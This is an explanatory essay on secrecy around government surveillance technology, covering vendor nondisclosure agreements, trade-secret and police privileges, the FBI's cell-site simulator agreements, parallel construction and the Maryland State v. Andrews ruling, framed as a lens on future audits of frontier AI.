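# Vendor secrecy in government surveillance technology and what it predicts for outside audits of frontier AI

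## What can vendors and agencies keep secret, and who is supposed to check them?

Surveillance technology is equipment and software for watching, locating or identifying people. It includes licence-plate readers, face-recognition programs, devices that locate mobile phones, and databases that combine their output. American police departments buy or rent much of it from private companies, called vendors here. Other buyers include defence ministries and intelligence services, and "agency" here means any public body that buys or rents the technology.

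*Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that police departments used to buy equipment and run it themselves. Vendors of cloud services now keep remote control of what they sell and gather data from thousands of departments on central servers. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government documents, does not apply to these companies, and no city council oversees their budgets. External oversight, by people outside both the vendor and the agency, therefore depends on what those two disclose, willingly or under compulsion.

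Governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies now also obtain frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, from private companies. It is not yet clear whether independent auditors will be able to examine these models and publish what they find. Years of disputes over surveillance technology are relevant because judges, defendants and legislators have tried to examine systems that vendors and agencies wanted to keep secret.

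### The layers of secrecy

No single law keeps such a system secret. Several arrangements overlap, and someone who gets past one of them often meets another.

A **nondisclosure agreement** (NDA) is a contract in which a party promises not to reveal specified information. The vendor and agency decide what it covers, and whoever benefits from the promise can waive it. The city of Tucson, Arizona, signed one with the Harris Corporation, a maker of cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone tower so that police can identify and locate the phones that connect. Truthout's *The NSA Comes Home* reproduces the wording, which barred the city from disclosing "any information pertaining to the Products" to anyone, including other government bodies, without Harris's written consent. The city also had to tell Harris about any public-records request and help the company decide what to release. Nathan Freed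 Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, objected that a clause this broad covers far more than engineering details and would also stop police from discussing whether they get warrants.

A **trade secret** is narrower. The federal definition (GovInfo, 2021) covers almost any kind of business or technical information, including computer code, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A company creates a trade secret by guarding the information, without anyone having to grant it, and loses it when the information becomes generally known. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, explains that the statute once referred to information unknown to "the public" but now refers to information unknown to another person who could profit from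 it.

That wording fits the law's origins. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, traces trade-secret law to rules of fair competition and commercial morality, and documents early Supreme Court decisions that rejected trade-secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that companies and governments have since turned the doctrine into a general tool of concealment and use it against journalists, whistleblowers and people challenging automated decisions. They accept that some of the contested material, such as the source code of software that governments rely on, can be a real trade secret, but argue that the public interest may still require some disclosure.

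Disclosing source code to a court carries a different risk from disclosing it to a competitor, who could sell a copy. A defence expert can read the code under a **protective order**, a court order that restricts who may see confidential material and how they may use it. The expert can then find errors but cannot lawfully use the code commercially. Companies accept such orders when they sue each other. In *X One, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides agreed to one for their "highly sensitive" information and trade secrets.

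The owner of a trade secret needs a **trade-secret privilege**, a rule of evidence created by legislators or courts, to refuse a court's demand for evidence on grounds of secrecy. The owner must claim the privilege, and a judge can refuse it. California's, in Justia's *CA Ev Code § 1060* (2024), applies only if secrecy will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". In criminal cases, Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1061* lets the judge hold a closed hearing with the owner, the prosecution, the defendant and defence counsel, though the defence may not use the hearing to obtain the secret itself. The judge must issue a protective order if the information needs protection and protecting it would neither conceal a fraud nor cause an injustice. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues for abolishing the privilege in criminal proceedings because it harms defendants,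 owners do not need it, and it gives them more protection than trade-secret law itself does.

Police have a separate privilege, which protects investigative methods rather than commercial property. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, finds the term in more than 1,100 federal opinions over roughly forty years. A judge decides whether the privilege applies and then weighs secrecy against the need for disclosure, often after a closed session with only the police side present. The article calls the current doctrine dangerously boundless but acknowledges that disclosure can make an investigative method useless. When someone leaked an FBI hacking tool to Reddit, developers fixed the flaw it exploited within twelve hours and the tool stopped working.

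**Public-records exemptions** let agencies withhold records that the public requests. Legislatures write the exemptions, agencies apply them, and a requester who disagrees can go to court. FOIA's Exemption 4 matters most to vendors, and the Department of Justice's guide to the Act divides it into two categories. The first is trade secrets, which the influential federal appeals court in Washington defines narrowly as commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices with a direct relationship to production. Under that definition, the court held that information about how an airbag performs, rather than how it is made, is not a trade secret. The second category is much larger and covers commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential. An agency may still withhold a record under this category even if the requester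 shows that it is not a trade secret. The Supreme Court changed the test for "confidential" in 2019, as the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains.

**Procurement secrecy** arises when an agency buys or borrows a technology through a route that keeps the acquisition, or its terms, from legislators and the public. It requires no legal claim. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes a Seattle council that approved a police surveillance drone without realising it, and elected representatives in San Diego who were only vaguely aware that an agency they supervised had deployed face recognition. Outside money makes this secrecy easier. The federal government funds a good deal of local surveillance equipment but does not require police to tell local representatives what they are acquiring, according to the Federation of American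 Scientists' *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021). A legislature can end this kind of secrecy by insisting on a separate vote, but only if it knows about the acquisition.

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other federal officials with delegated authority to make the initial decision to **classify** information, so a vendor or county sheriff cannot make it. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would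 do to national security.

The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The executive branch mostly enforces these limits itself. The official who classified a document can declassify it, as can a successor or supervisor. People with authorised access may challenge a marking, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to remove an improper one, subject to appeal to the president. Officials may also release properly classified information if the public interest outweighs the damage, but this is discretionary and gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court. Agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if their existence is itself classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*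 suggests that Congress may want to examine the practice of letting the executive branch set so much of this policy.

### The overseers and what they need to know

A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant relies on what the police put in the application, usually with nobody there to argue the other side. The judge needs to know what technology the police plan to use, what it collects, and how many people besides the suspect it will collect from. An application that mentions only "a confidential source" or "investigative means" gives the judge no reason to ask about the technology.

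To contest a surveillance method, a defendant first has to know that police used it. As *Law Enforcement Privilege* puts it, "You can't question a secret you haven't been told." The article points to the Supreme Court's rulings against warrantless wiretapping of a phone booth, warrantless searches of mobile phones, and the collection of 12,898 location points from one person's phone. All of them came from defendants who had found out what the police did. A defendant also has to know how the method works and how often it errs, because a legal search can still pick out the wrong person.

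Legislators need information before the money is spent, and some American cities require this by law. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* describes ordinances that require an agency to submit a plan for any surveillance technology, allow elected officials to reject both the plan and the technology, and require regular reports on the technology's use.

An auditor or inspector general (an official who investigates a government department independently of its managers) needs records of how a system was used and, to check its accuracy, the system itself. Usage records can be enough to show that an agency broke its own rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency had not always followed the statute and policies on cell-site simulators. Testing whether a product works is harder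 when the vendor controls access to it. Stanley and Yu report that Flock, which sells licence-plate readers, has kept the security research company IPVM from testing its products. IPVM cannot simply buy one, because Flock controls deployment through the cloud.

Journalists and the public need to know that a system exists, what it costs, what rules govern it and how well it performs. When they obtain documents, they sometimes find what official overseers missed. A resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, used records requests to obtain documents indicating that Flock employees were regularly watching live video from the company's cameras, including cameras at a Jewish community centre's pool and gymnastics area. The controversy reached the city council while it was considering a contract with Flock.

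The people who are supposed to check vendors and agencies also depend on one another for information. A defence lawyer may first hear of a device from a newspaper, and a council may learn of it from a lawsuit. Hiding a technology's existence therefore does more damage than hiding its source code, because it keeps all of them from checking it.

### An invented example: the face-matching tool

Suppose a city police department licenses a tool that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of booking photographs and returns a ranked list of possible matches. The department pays with a federal grant and buys through a cooperative purchasing agreement, which *Procurement Power* (2025) criticises as a way around competitive bidding. The council approves the purchase, listed as "investigative software, annual renewal", in a single vote on a batch of forty items. The licence contains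 an NDA like Tucson's.

Some months later a man robs a shop. A detective runs a still from the shop's camera, and the tool returns ten faces. The detective thinks the fourth looks right and shows that photograph to the shop assistant, who says it is the robber. The warrant application truthfully states that a witness identified the suspect, but the judge does not learn that the photograph came from a software search, or that the software ranked three other people higher. This practice is called parallel construction. Investigators build a second trail of evidence to use in court so that they do not have to reveal the original method there.

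The defence lawyer might never find out. If she does, she will want the list of ten, the tool's error rates and a chance to test it. The vendor claims a trade-secret privilege over the software, and the department claims the police privilege over how it runs searches. A reporter asks the city for the contract and any accuracy tests. The department notifies the vendor, which replies that the tests are confidential commercial information. The city auditor can demand the department's own search logs, but the software runs on the vendor's servers and the licence bars outside testing.

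| Overseer | What it needs here | What blocks it | Who can remove the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge issuing the warrant | The fact of the face search and the suspect's rank | NDA; police silence | Police, by disclosing; the judge, by asking |
| Defendant | The ten faces, error rates, access for testing | Trade-secret privilege; police privilege | Trial judge |
| City council | What the "renewal" is and what rules apply | Procurement secrecy; NDA | Council, by requiring a separate vote |
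| City auditor | Search logs and a way to test the tool | NDA; vendor's control of the software | Vendor, by consent; city, by negotiating audit rights |
| Press and public | Contract, policies, accuracy tests | Public-records exemption; NDA | Department, or a court |

Classification does not appear in the table because neither the city nor the vendor can classify information. If an intelligence agency licensed the same tool, classification could cover the contract, the accuracy tests and the fact that the agency uses face matching at all. An outside expert would then need both a protective order and the government's permission to see classified material.

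### How a contract reaches people who never signed it

The reporter, the defendant and the council in the example promised the vendor nothing, and the department cannot sign away their statutory rights. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that an agency cannot make enforceable promises to keep public records confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *County cannot promise confidentiality in discrimination settlement* (1997). A Tennessee appeals court called such agreements "repugnant", according to the same organization's *City cannot use agreement to keep settlement secret* (1999). Both cases concerned lawsuit settlements, not technology purchases, but California has a statute that covers purchases. Under *Government Code section 7928.801*, as published by Public.Law, a signed purchase contract is a public record, including the price, and a clause that treats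 the contract as the vendor's confidential record is void. The section leaves other exemptions in place, so the reporter would get the price but might not get the accuracy tests.

When the department keeps its promise of secrecy, everyone who relies on it for the facts goes without them. Tucson's agreement made an exception for court-ordered disclosures. But it gave courts no way to find out that police had used the device, as Truthout noted, so a judge would not know there was anything to disclose.

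Even a void secrecy clause can keep records from the public until someone challenges it. A department that discloses them risks a dispute with its supplier and perhaps losing the tool. If it refuses, the requester has to find a lawyer. Tucson's police cited their agreement with Harris as one reason for withholding records from a journalist. The Arizona ACLU then had to ask a court for the records, arguing that the city had let Harris dictate how it complied with the state's records law.

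An NDA and the other layers also reinforce each other. The NDA is evidence that the vendor took reasonable measures to protect its information, which is one of the two requirements for a trade secret, and it helps an agency argue that a document is confidential under a records law. Some cell-site simulator agreements required police to withhold information even from a court that ordered its release. *Law Enforcement Privilege* argues that such a promise is, or should be, unenforceable under contract law. The police privilege gave the clause legal weight because it provided a ground for refusal that a judge had to consider.

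## What did the FBI's cell-site simulator agreements require, and what happened in court?

The FBI required dozens of American police forces to promise that they would withhold information even from a court that ordered its release. The police had to agree before they could buy cell-site simulators from the Harris Corporation, which sold them under names such as StingRay, KingFish and Hailstorm.

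### How the device finds a phone

Police normally start with a suspect's phone number and a rough idea of where the phone is. NeMoyer (2015) described the usual steps when deciding *Matter of New York Civ. Liberties Union v Erie County Sheriff's Off*, a records dispute in Buffalo, New York. The phone company gives investigators the phone's serial number and may tell them which towers it has been using. Officers enter the serial number into the simulator and take it to the area on foot, by car or by aircraft. The phone connects to the simulator, and a map shows roughly where the phone is. The estimate narrows as the officers move closer, until they may be able to pick out a single door.

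*State v. Andrews* (Leahy, 2016) quotes at length the testimony of a Baltimore detective, John Haley, who explained the simulator's readings. The display looks like a clock face and might show a signal coming from one o'clock, with a number beside it. A reading of 80 meant that he was fairly close, and 40 meant that the phone was probably within 20 yards. The phone does not have to be in use. If a call is in progress, the simulator cannot pull the phone off the real network until the call ends. Haley agreed that the equipment sends a signal through the wall of a house to reach a phone inside.

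The simulator recognises its target by serial number, and to find that number it makes other nearby phones identify themselves too. NeMoyer noted that the simulator displays the location of other phones on at least the same network and can apparently store what it collects. Christopher Corbitt, a Tallahassee police officer, told a closed court hearing in 2010 that the equipment "is evaluating all the handsets in the area". In that case he had stood at every door and window of an apartment complex with a portable unit. Nakashima (2015) reported his testimony in the *Washington Post* article *Secrecy around Police Surveillance Equipment Proves a Case’s Undoing*, which the Daily Herald also ran as *Police secretive about use of phone monitoring devices*.

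It is less clear whether police could also listen to calls. Haley said that Baltimore's device did not capture calls or data. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Stingrays* says that some configurations can intercept the contents of communications. NeMoyer found the evidence before him inconclusive.

### How a sale led to an FBI agreement

The arrangement began when Harris asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, to restrict police purchases of its trackers. It did so as early as May 2010, according to *Feds can't agree on StingRay NDA*, an article by the public-records site MuckRock. Emails obtained by the ACLU of Northern California indicate that Harris made the request because the FBI was worried about the spread of such equipment. In an April 2011 letter, quoted in MuckRock's *FCC correspondence with Harris Corp. re*, Harris proposed that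 it sell only to public-safety and law-enforcement officials, and that state and local forces be required to "advance coordinate" both the purchase and the use of the equipment with the FBI. The FCC adopted the coordination condition word for word in March 2012.

From then on, according to MuckRock's *FBI changes tactics on StingRay NDA denials*, Harris told the FBI about each police force that asked for the equipment, and the FBI sent the force a template agreement to sign before it could buy. Documents from the Erie County Sheriff's Office, the defendant in the Buffalo case, show that Harris wrote to the sheriff on 5 June 2012 advertising its equipment, and the office drew up a purchase order three days later. On 29 June the FBI sent the office an agreement, which opened with a statement that Harris had told the Bureau of the request. The June order fell through, but the office placed another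 in December. It had already bought equipment in 2008, and the orders came to about $350,000 in all.

The FBI wrote to the sheriff's office that police "must coordinate" with the Bureau to complete the agreement, consistent with the FCC's conditions. But Julius Knapp, who ran the FCC's engineering office, wrote that the Commission did not require police to sign nondisclosure agreements with the FBI before acquiring or using the equipment. FCC chairman Tom Wheeler gave senators the same answer in a letter quoted in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Wheeler's Response to Sens Re*. He added that the FCC had expected local police to use the equipment "under the auspices of the FBI".

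The FCC had therefore given the FBI a say in every sale, and the FBI used it to demand secrecy. The FBI was already demanding secrecy before the March 2012 condition, as Baltimore's August 2011 agreement shows. No statute or regulation required sheriffs to conceal the device from judges, but they agreed to do so in order to get the equipment.

### The eleven conditions

The Erie County agreement, published as the FBI's *Acquisition of Wireless Collection Equipment/Technology and Non-Disclosure Obligations* (2012), contains eleven numbered conditions. In shortened form, the sheriff's office promised the following:

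1. It has legal authority to use the equipment and will use it only for public safety or criminal investigations.
2. It alone is liable for any violation of federal law, even if the FBI approved the sale.
3. Its operators will meet the FBI's training standards.
4. It will coordinate with the FBI before using the equipment, so that their operations do not interfere with each other.
5. It will tell the public, and anyone else outside law enforcement, nothing about the equipment.
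6. It will tell other police forces and government agencies nothing without the FBI's written approval.
7. In civil and criminal cases it will reveal only "the evidentiary results" unless the FBI approves more in writing, and it will warn the FBI if a prosecutor or court is considering wider disclosure.
8. If the FBI asks, it will seek dismissal of a case rather than reveal, or let others reveal, information that could compromise the equipment.
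9. It will immediately send the FBI any court order requiring disclosure.
10. It will not publicise that it has bought or uses the equipment.
11. It will immediately tell the FBI, by telephone and in writing, about any public-records request, demand from a defendant or legislative inquiry, so that the FBI can try to prevent disclosure.

The seventh condition covers every stage of a case, including warrant applications, discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), court-ordered disclosure, grand jury hearings, testimony and appeals. "Evidentiary results" are what the search turned up, such as the fact that a suspect was in a particular building. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* points out that police could give a judge that fact without consulting the FBI, but needed the FBI's written permission to explain how they knew it. Officers who wanted to avoid waiting for permission therefore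 had a reason to tell the judge less.

Under the liability clause, the sheriff's office took sole responsibility for using the equipment lawfully, yet it also promised not to describe the equipment to the judges who would decide whether its use was lawful. The FBI justified the secrecy by saying that suspects who learned about the equipment could evade it.

A sheriff does not usually decide whether a prosecution continues, so the FBI expected police forces with little influence over prosecutions to name the prosecutor's office, so that the agreement could include it too. In Baltimore, the State's Attorney, the city's chief prosecutor, was a party to the agreement and promised to seek dismissal whenever the FBI asked, even though the FBI had no formal role in state prosecutions.

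Harris also had its own confidentiality terms, as in Tucson. Danny Porter, the district attorney of Gwinnett County, Georgia, told a television station that an agreement with the company barred prosecutors from revealing the device's existence even in court. Mocek (2014) quoted the remark when requesting the agreements in *Nondisclosure agreements with Harris Corp and FBI (Gwinnett County Police)*.

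### How the text became public

Requesters took about eighteen months to piece together what the police had signed. In October 2013 the FBI released a blank template after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued for it. It withheld three of the six pages and blacked out even the title. In April 2014 the head of the FBI's tracking technology unit confirmed in an affidavit for the Tucson records lawsuit that the FBI had such agreements with local police, and quoted a few passages.

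That September, police in Tacoma, Washington, released a copy to Phil Mocek, the MuckRock user who later asked about Gwinnett County. Its title, opening paragraph and signature page were legible, so MuckRock could recognise the earlier document as the blank form. The opening paragraph also showed that Harris told the FBI about prospective buyers and that the Bureau was relying on the FCC. In December the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* obtained Minnesota's copy, which showed that the agreement had eleven conditions, six of them readable.

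The full text of the FBI agreement came from Erie County. In June 2014, the NYCLU asked the sheriff's office for eight categories of records, including agreements, policies and a count of investigations. The office refused the entire request and gave eight reasons, among them trade secrets, personal privacy and not having the records. Its lawyers later told NeMoyer that all eight reasons applied to all eight categories, a claim the judge wrote "could never have made any sense". The office ignored the NYCLU's appeal and released 21 pages only after the group sued, with nearly all of the FBI agreement blacked out.

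The FBI also opposed disclosure, according to WBFO's *Judge rules against Sheriff's Department over FOIL request* (2015). The sheriff's office argued that federal rules against exporting military surveillance technology, or revealing it to foreigners, prevented release. Courthouse News reported that NeMoyer rejected that argument because the NYCLU was not a "foreign person". After reading the unredacted documents in private, he wrote of the FBI's instructions to conceal the device from the public, "If that is not an instruction that affects the public, nothing is." On 17 March 2015 he ordered the office to release the documents.

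The sheriff's office complied on 7 April. Because the FBI had used a template, one county judge's ruling revealed roughly what police forces elsewhere had promised. The FBI still refused to name those forces. It first told MuckRock that it could not find its list of forces with the equipment, and then that it could not release the list.

### What police told judges

Some officers had long avoided mentioning the device. The ACLU of Florida published a police email whose writer explained that officers simply said in reports and depositions that they had "received information from a confidential source regarding the location of the suspect", and that nobody had yet challenged this. In testimony published by Privacy SOS, a blog of the ACLU of Massachusetts, a Tallahassee officer said police had never sought a search warrant based solely on the device. The officer believed its readings could establish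 probable cause, the level of suspicion a warrant requires, but preferred not to reveal the device in a document.

In Tacoma, a newspaper found that judges had unknowingly approved use of the device in almost 200 cases. The local court responded by requiring police to disclose its use. In Erie County, the records that NeMoyer ordered released showed at least 47 uses between May 2010 and October 2014. The sheriff's office appears to have obtained a court order for only one of them, though the sheriff had told county legislators that the device was subject to "judicial review". That order required less evidence than a warrant.

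Police in Rochester, New York, also signed an FBI agreement, but it evidently did not stop them from going to a judge. According to the NYCLU, they used their device 13 times between January 2012 and May 2015. They obtained search warrants for six uses and lesser federal court orders for three. They had no court authorisation for the other four, and said that three rested on a cooperating person's consent and one on an emergency.

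Baltimore used the technology on a far larger scale. On 8 April 2015, the day after the Erie County release, Detective Emmanuel Cabreja testified that the city's police had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. He said he had used them 600 to 800 times himself in under two years, according to the Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore Police used secret technology to track cellphones in thousands of cases*. Tallahassee had counted 250 investigations over roughly the same period. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Harris's statement to the FCC that police used the device only in emergencies.

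Cabreja brought Baltimore's agreement to court. The Century Foundation noted that it was almost identical to Erie County's. He testified that the FBI had coached him on what to say. He answered yes when asked whether he thought the agreement required him to withhold evidence from the court even if a judge ordered him to produce it.

### The Florida plea and the dismissal clause

In March 2013 Tadrae McKenzie, an 18-year-old in Tallahassee, and two friends used BB guns to rob a man of $130 worth of marijuana. Florida treated this as robbery with a deadly weapon, which carried at least four years in prison. Police traced McKenzie to a house and followed him when he drove off in the morning. He confessed after they stopped the car.

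The defence lawyers wondered how the police had found the house. Officers had obtained cell-tower records from Verizon, so the lawyers hired an expert, John Sawicki, to map the locations. The points fell in three parts of the city, and Sawicki concluded that such data could not identify a single house. When the lawyers questioned the lead investigator, he conceded the records had not been enough and referred them to Corbitt, saying, "I don't know the magic behind it." Corbitt acknowledged using a cell-tower simulator but said an agreement with the FBI prevented him from explaining how it worked.

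The defence then asked the judge, Frank Sheffield, to make Corbitt bring the device to court. The prosecutor argued that an exemption in the state's records law protected the details. Sheffield disagreed and signed the order on 2 December 2014. Two days before Corbitt was due to appear, prosecutors offered McKenzie a plea to a minor offence with six months' probation. He accepted, and the defence never saw the device.

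The timing and generosity of the offer suggest that prosecutors gave up a strong case to protect the equipment. But they also had another reason to settle, since the defence was contesting the traffic stop because the victim's descriptions of the robbers were vague and did not closely match McKenzie. If the court had found the stop unlawful, prosecutors might have lost the evidence that came from it.

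In March 2015, when NeMoyer's ruling revealed the dismissal clause, Privacy SOS's *FBI would rather shield its surveillance powers from judicial review than prosecute* went further and inferred that the FBI had ordered the deal, calling it "highly likely" that McKenzie had benefited from a federal policy. Later that year an FBI spokesman, Christopher Allen, told the *Washington Post* that the Bureau would require dismissal only as a "last resort" and had never invoked the clause. Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following* quotes his statement alongside the newspaper's finding that prosecutors had settled some cases rather than risk revealing details in court.

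Both accounts can be true, because a prosecutor who knows about the clause may settle before the FBI has reason to request dismissal. Some reports confused agreeing to such a request with receiving one. The Washington Times (2015) wrote that police in Buffalo and St. Louis "were told to drop criminal cases", but the Erie County agreement contains only a promise to seek dismissal if the FBI asks. As of 2015, the public record showed prosecutors bargaining away cases in which the device was at issue, but no FBI request to dismiss one.

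Allen also said that the agreements did not stop police from disclosing that they had used the equipment. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on giving courts "any information" beyond the results. Corbitt's conduct fit the FBI's interpretation, since he admitted using a simulator and refused only to explain it. Cabreja had understood the agreement much more broadly, and its wording supports his reading.

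### *State v. Andrews*

The fullest judicial examination of an FBI agreement came in a case about a Baltimore shooting. In April 2014, someone shot three people who were trying to buy drugs. A witness picked Kerron Andrews out of a set of photographs, and police got a warrant for his arrest but could not find him.

Detective Michael Spinnato learned Andrews's phone number from an informant and applied for a pen-register order. A pen register records the numbers a phone dials, and the order usually also permits recording incoming numbers. Maryland judges could grant such an order if the information was likely to be relevant to an investigation, which is easier to show than probable cause. Spinnato certified that police would learn about Andrews's location from the numbers, locations and subscribers of the phones in contact with his. He also asked to use a "Cellular Tracking Device", without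 saying what that was. A judge signed the order on 5 May.

The phone company, Sprint, sent coordinates that placed the phone within a radius of 200 to 1,600 metres. Officers followed the coordinates to a group of 30 to 35 apartments, where Haley used a Hailstorm to find the right one. A woman let the officers in, and they arrested Andrews on the couch with the phone in his pocket. They then got a warrant to search the home and found a gun in the couch cushions.

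Andrews's lawyer asked for the prosecution's evidence in July 2014, but the replies did not mention how police had found him. In November the defence asked specifically for all evidence on that point. On 8 January 2015 the prosecution answered that it "does not possess information related to the method used". The prosecutor, who was still waiting for the paperwork, did not email the defence until 6 May to say that, as she understood it, the police technical team had used a stingray.

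The prosecutor may not have known in January, but the technical team certainly did. Her office had signed the 2011 agreement not to disclose such information. An arrangement like this can keep a defendant uninformed even if the lawyer answering the request believes the answer is true.

The trial court found that a lead detective had intentionally withheld two photo line-ups whose results helped Andrews, and it barred the detective from testifying. It did not find that the use of the Hailstorm had been intentionally withheld, but it gave the defence more time to challenge the device because the prosecution had disclosed it so late. Haley's testimony, the first real account of the device in the case, then persuaded the judge to exclude the gun. The state appealed.

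Maryland's intermediate appeals court upheld that decision in March 2016. Judge Andrea Leahy wrote that people reasonably expect police not to turn their phones into real-time tracking devices. Using a simulator is therefore a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Police need a warrant, or an equivalent order based on probable cause, unless an established exception applies, such as an emergency.

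The state argued that the device only read an identifying number that phones send out all the time, and that Andrews had voluntarily shared his location with his phone company. Leahy answered that the Hailstorm made the phone respond and gave its location directly to police, without a phone company receiving it from Andrews and passing it on.

The state also argued that the pen-register order was equivalent to a warrant because it contained the words "probable cause". Leahy found that the order used those words only for the weaker test of relevance. The application had not named or described the Hailstorm, limited the search area, explained what police would do with the data, or disclosed that the device might collect information from bystanders' phones. The judge who signed the order could have expected a list of phone numbers, "not a real-time fix on" the suspect's location.

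Leahy rejected the argument that officers had relied in good faith on the later search warrant, because they had obtained it using a location that their misleading application had helped them find. Without that location, nothing connected Andrews to the apartment. The phone from his pocket could still be used as evidence, because police had a valid warrant for his arrest and he did not appeal on that point.

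In the opinion, the FBI agreement is a problem for judges as well as defendants. A court has to weigh a search's intrusion on privacy against the public interest in it, and Leahy wrote that this requires understanding "why and how the search is to be conducted". An agreement that keeps those details from the court obstructs its ability to decide whether the search is constitutional. She concluded that the agreement appeared to be why police had sought a pen-register order instead of a warrant, and called the state's efforts to protect the Hailstorm "inimical to the constitutional principles we revere".

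These remarks did not void the agreement. Andrews won because police had searched without a proper warrant, but secrecy also weakened the state's case on appeal. The state complained that Haley's account was "rather summary", but it had not offered a fuller one, and Leahy presumed this was because of the agreement. When police search without a warrant, the state has to justify the search, so gaps in the evidence count against the state. The record also did not show whether the FBI had given Haley permission to testify.

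Wessler, the ACLU lawyer who had objected to Tucson's agreement, called the ruling the first American appellate opinion to address fully whether police must tell a judge about a simulator and get a warrant, according to The Intercept's *Maryland Appellate Court Rebukes Police for Concealing Use of Stingrays*. Fortune (2016) reported that Baltimore's public defender had begun reviewing nearly 2,000 earlier investigations involving the device and had identified 200 in which people had gone to prison on evidence that was now open to question.

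## Did the secrecy end once the agreements were exposed?

By the spring of 2016, the FBI's terms were public and an appeals court had condemned their effect on judges. The FBI appears to have stopped imposing these terms on police forces that bought their own cell-site simulators, but it kept imposing similar ones on forces that borrowed the FBI's simulators. Police have also left newer tools out of their reports, sometimes without any agreement requiring it.

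### What the FBI's later records show

L3Harris Technologies, the successor to the Harris Corporation, announced that it would no longer sell simulators to state and local police. Journalists reported in 2020 that police were turning to Tactical Support Equipment, which sells devices made by the Canadian firm Octasic. In 2021 the ACLU asked the FBI for its recent agreements, including any that covered the new supplier. Five months later the FBI replied that it would neither confirm nor deny having such records. The ACLU appealed and sued in New York, and the FBI released documents in June 2022. In April 2023 the FBI lifted some of its redactions.

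Many of the documents were from 2011 to 2015 and gave more examples of the agreements already known. The ACLU found nothing in the documents from after 2018 to suggest that the FBI still demanded an agreement when a force bought its own simulator. In a June 2023 press release, the ACLU said the FBI had "retreated" after intense criticism. Criticism may well have been the cause, but L3Harris's departure also removed the seller whose customers the FBI had been vetting. The lack of agreements in a partly redacted set of documents is also weaker evidence than a written policy against them would be.

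The evidence on borrowed equipment is more direct. An FBI email of 7 May 2020 noted that the people assigned to an investigation had "read and acknowledged" the Bureau's nondisclosure agreement. A week later, in an email about an urgent request for help, the FBI set out terms that included these:

- Police must contact the FBI immediately if anyone requests information about its help, or if they intend to use such information publicly.
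- The FBI will use "all appropriate legal means" to limit testimony about the technology in state and local proceedings.
- Information from the equipment is "FOR LEAD PURPOSES ONLY", and police may not use it as primary evidence in affidavits, hearings or trials.
- Police must corroborate the target's location by other, independent methods that would be admissible at trial.

The FBI again cited the risk that suspects would evade the equipment. At least one local official had objected to terms like these. In a 2015 email exchange, the official expressed "serious reservations" about signing an agreement that could put prosecutors in the position of "compromising their statutory and ethical duties".

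A federal agency imposed this silence, so the Justice Department could end it by changing its own policy. A city could also refuse to borrow the device on these terms, but its police would probably be asking for it during a manhunt, when refusing would be hard.

### How a lead disappears from a case

The FBI was using the "lead purposes" wording before the Erie County release. In September 2014, Special Agent James Finch sent almost the same language to the police chief of Oklahoma City, according to The Intercept's *FBI Told Cops to Recreate Evidence From Secret Cell Phone Trackers* (2016). Finch suggested "historical cellular analysis", meaning the phone company's past location records, as one way to corroborate the simulator's findings. Wessler, the ACLU lawyer, called the instruction "evidence laundering" and said he had never seen such explicit language in an FBI agreement.

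The two conditions, treating the reading as a lead and corroborating it independently, result in parallel construction. Suppose a borrowed simulator leads officers to an apartment. They cannot base a warrant application on its reading, so they get records from the phone company or watch the building until the suspect comes out. The application then describes the records or the sighting. It may be entirely true, but the judge does not learn what led the officers to the building. The Drug Enforcement Administration did something similar with its Hemisphere programme. It gave agents access to a huge store of AT&T's past phone records, then told them to subpoena the same records so that the case file would show a separate, ordinary source.

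Officers ought to corroborate a reading before they force a door, because readings can be wrong. But leaving out the original lead is harmful, because the lawfulness of later evidence can depend on how police got that lead. Kerron Andrews kept the gun out of his trial in Baltimore because the warrant to search the apartment rested on a location that police had obtained unlawfully. If the officers had given some other reason for being at that door, and nobody had mentioned the Hailstorm, his lawyer would have had nothing to challenge.

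The word "primary" leaves officers some room to mention the device to a judge. But they would have to call the FBI first, and the FBI has said it will try to limit what they say.

Substitute evidence can also fail to support the police account of an investigation, as the cell-tower records did in Tadrae McKenzie's case in Tallahassee. Finch recommended the same kind of record to Oklahoma City.

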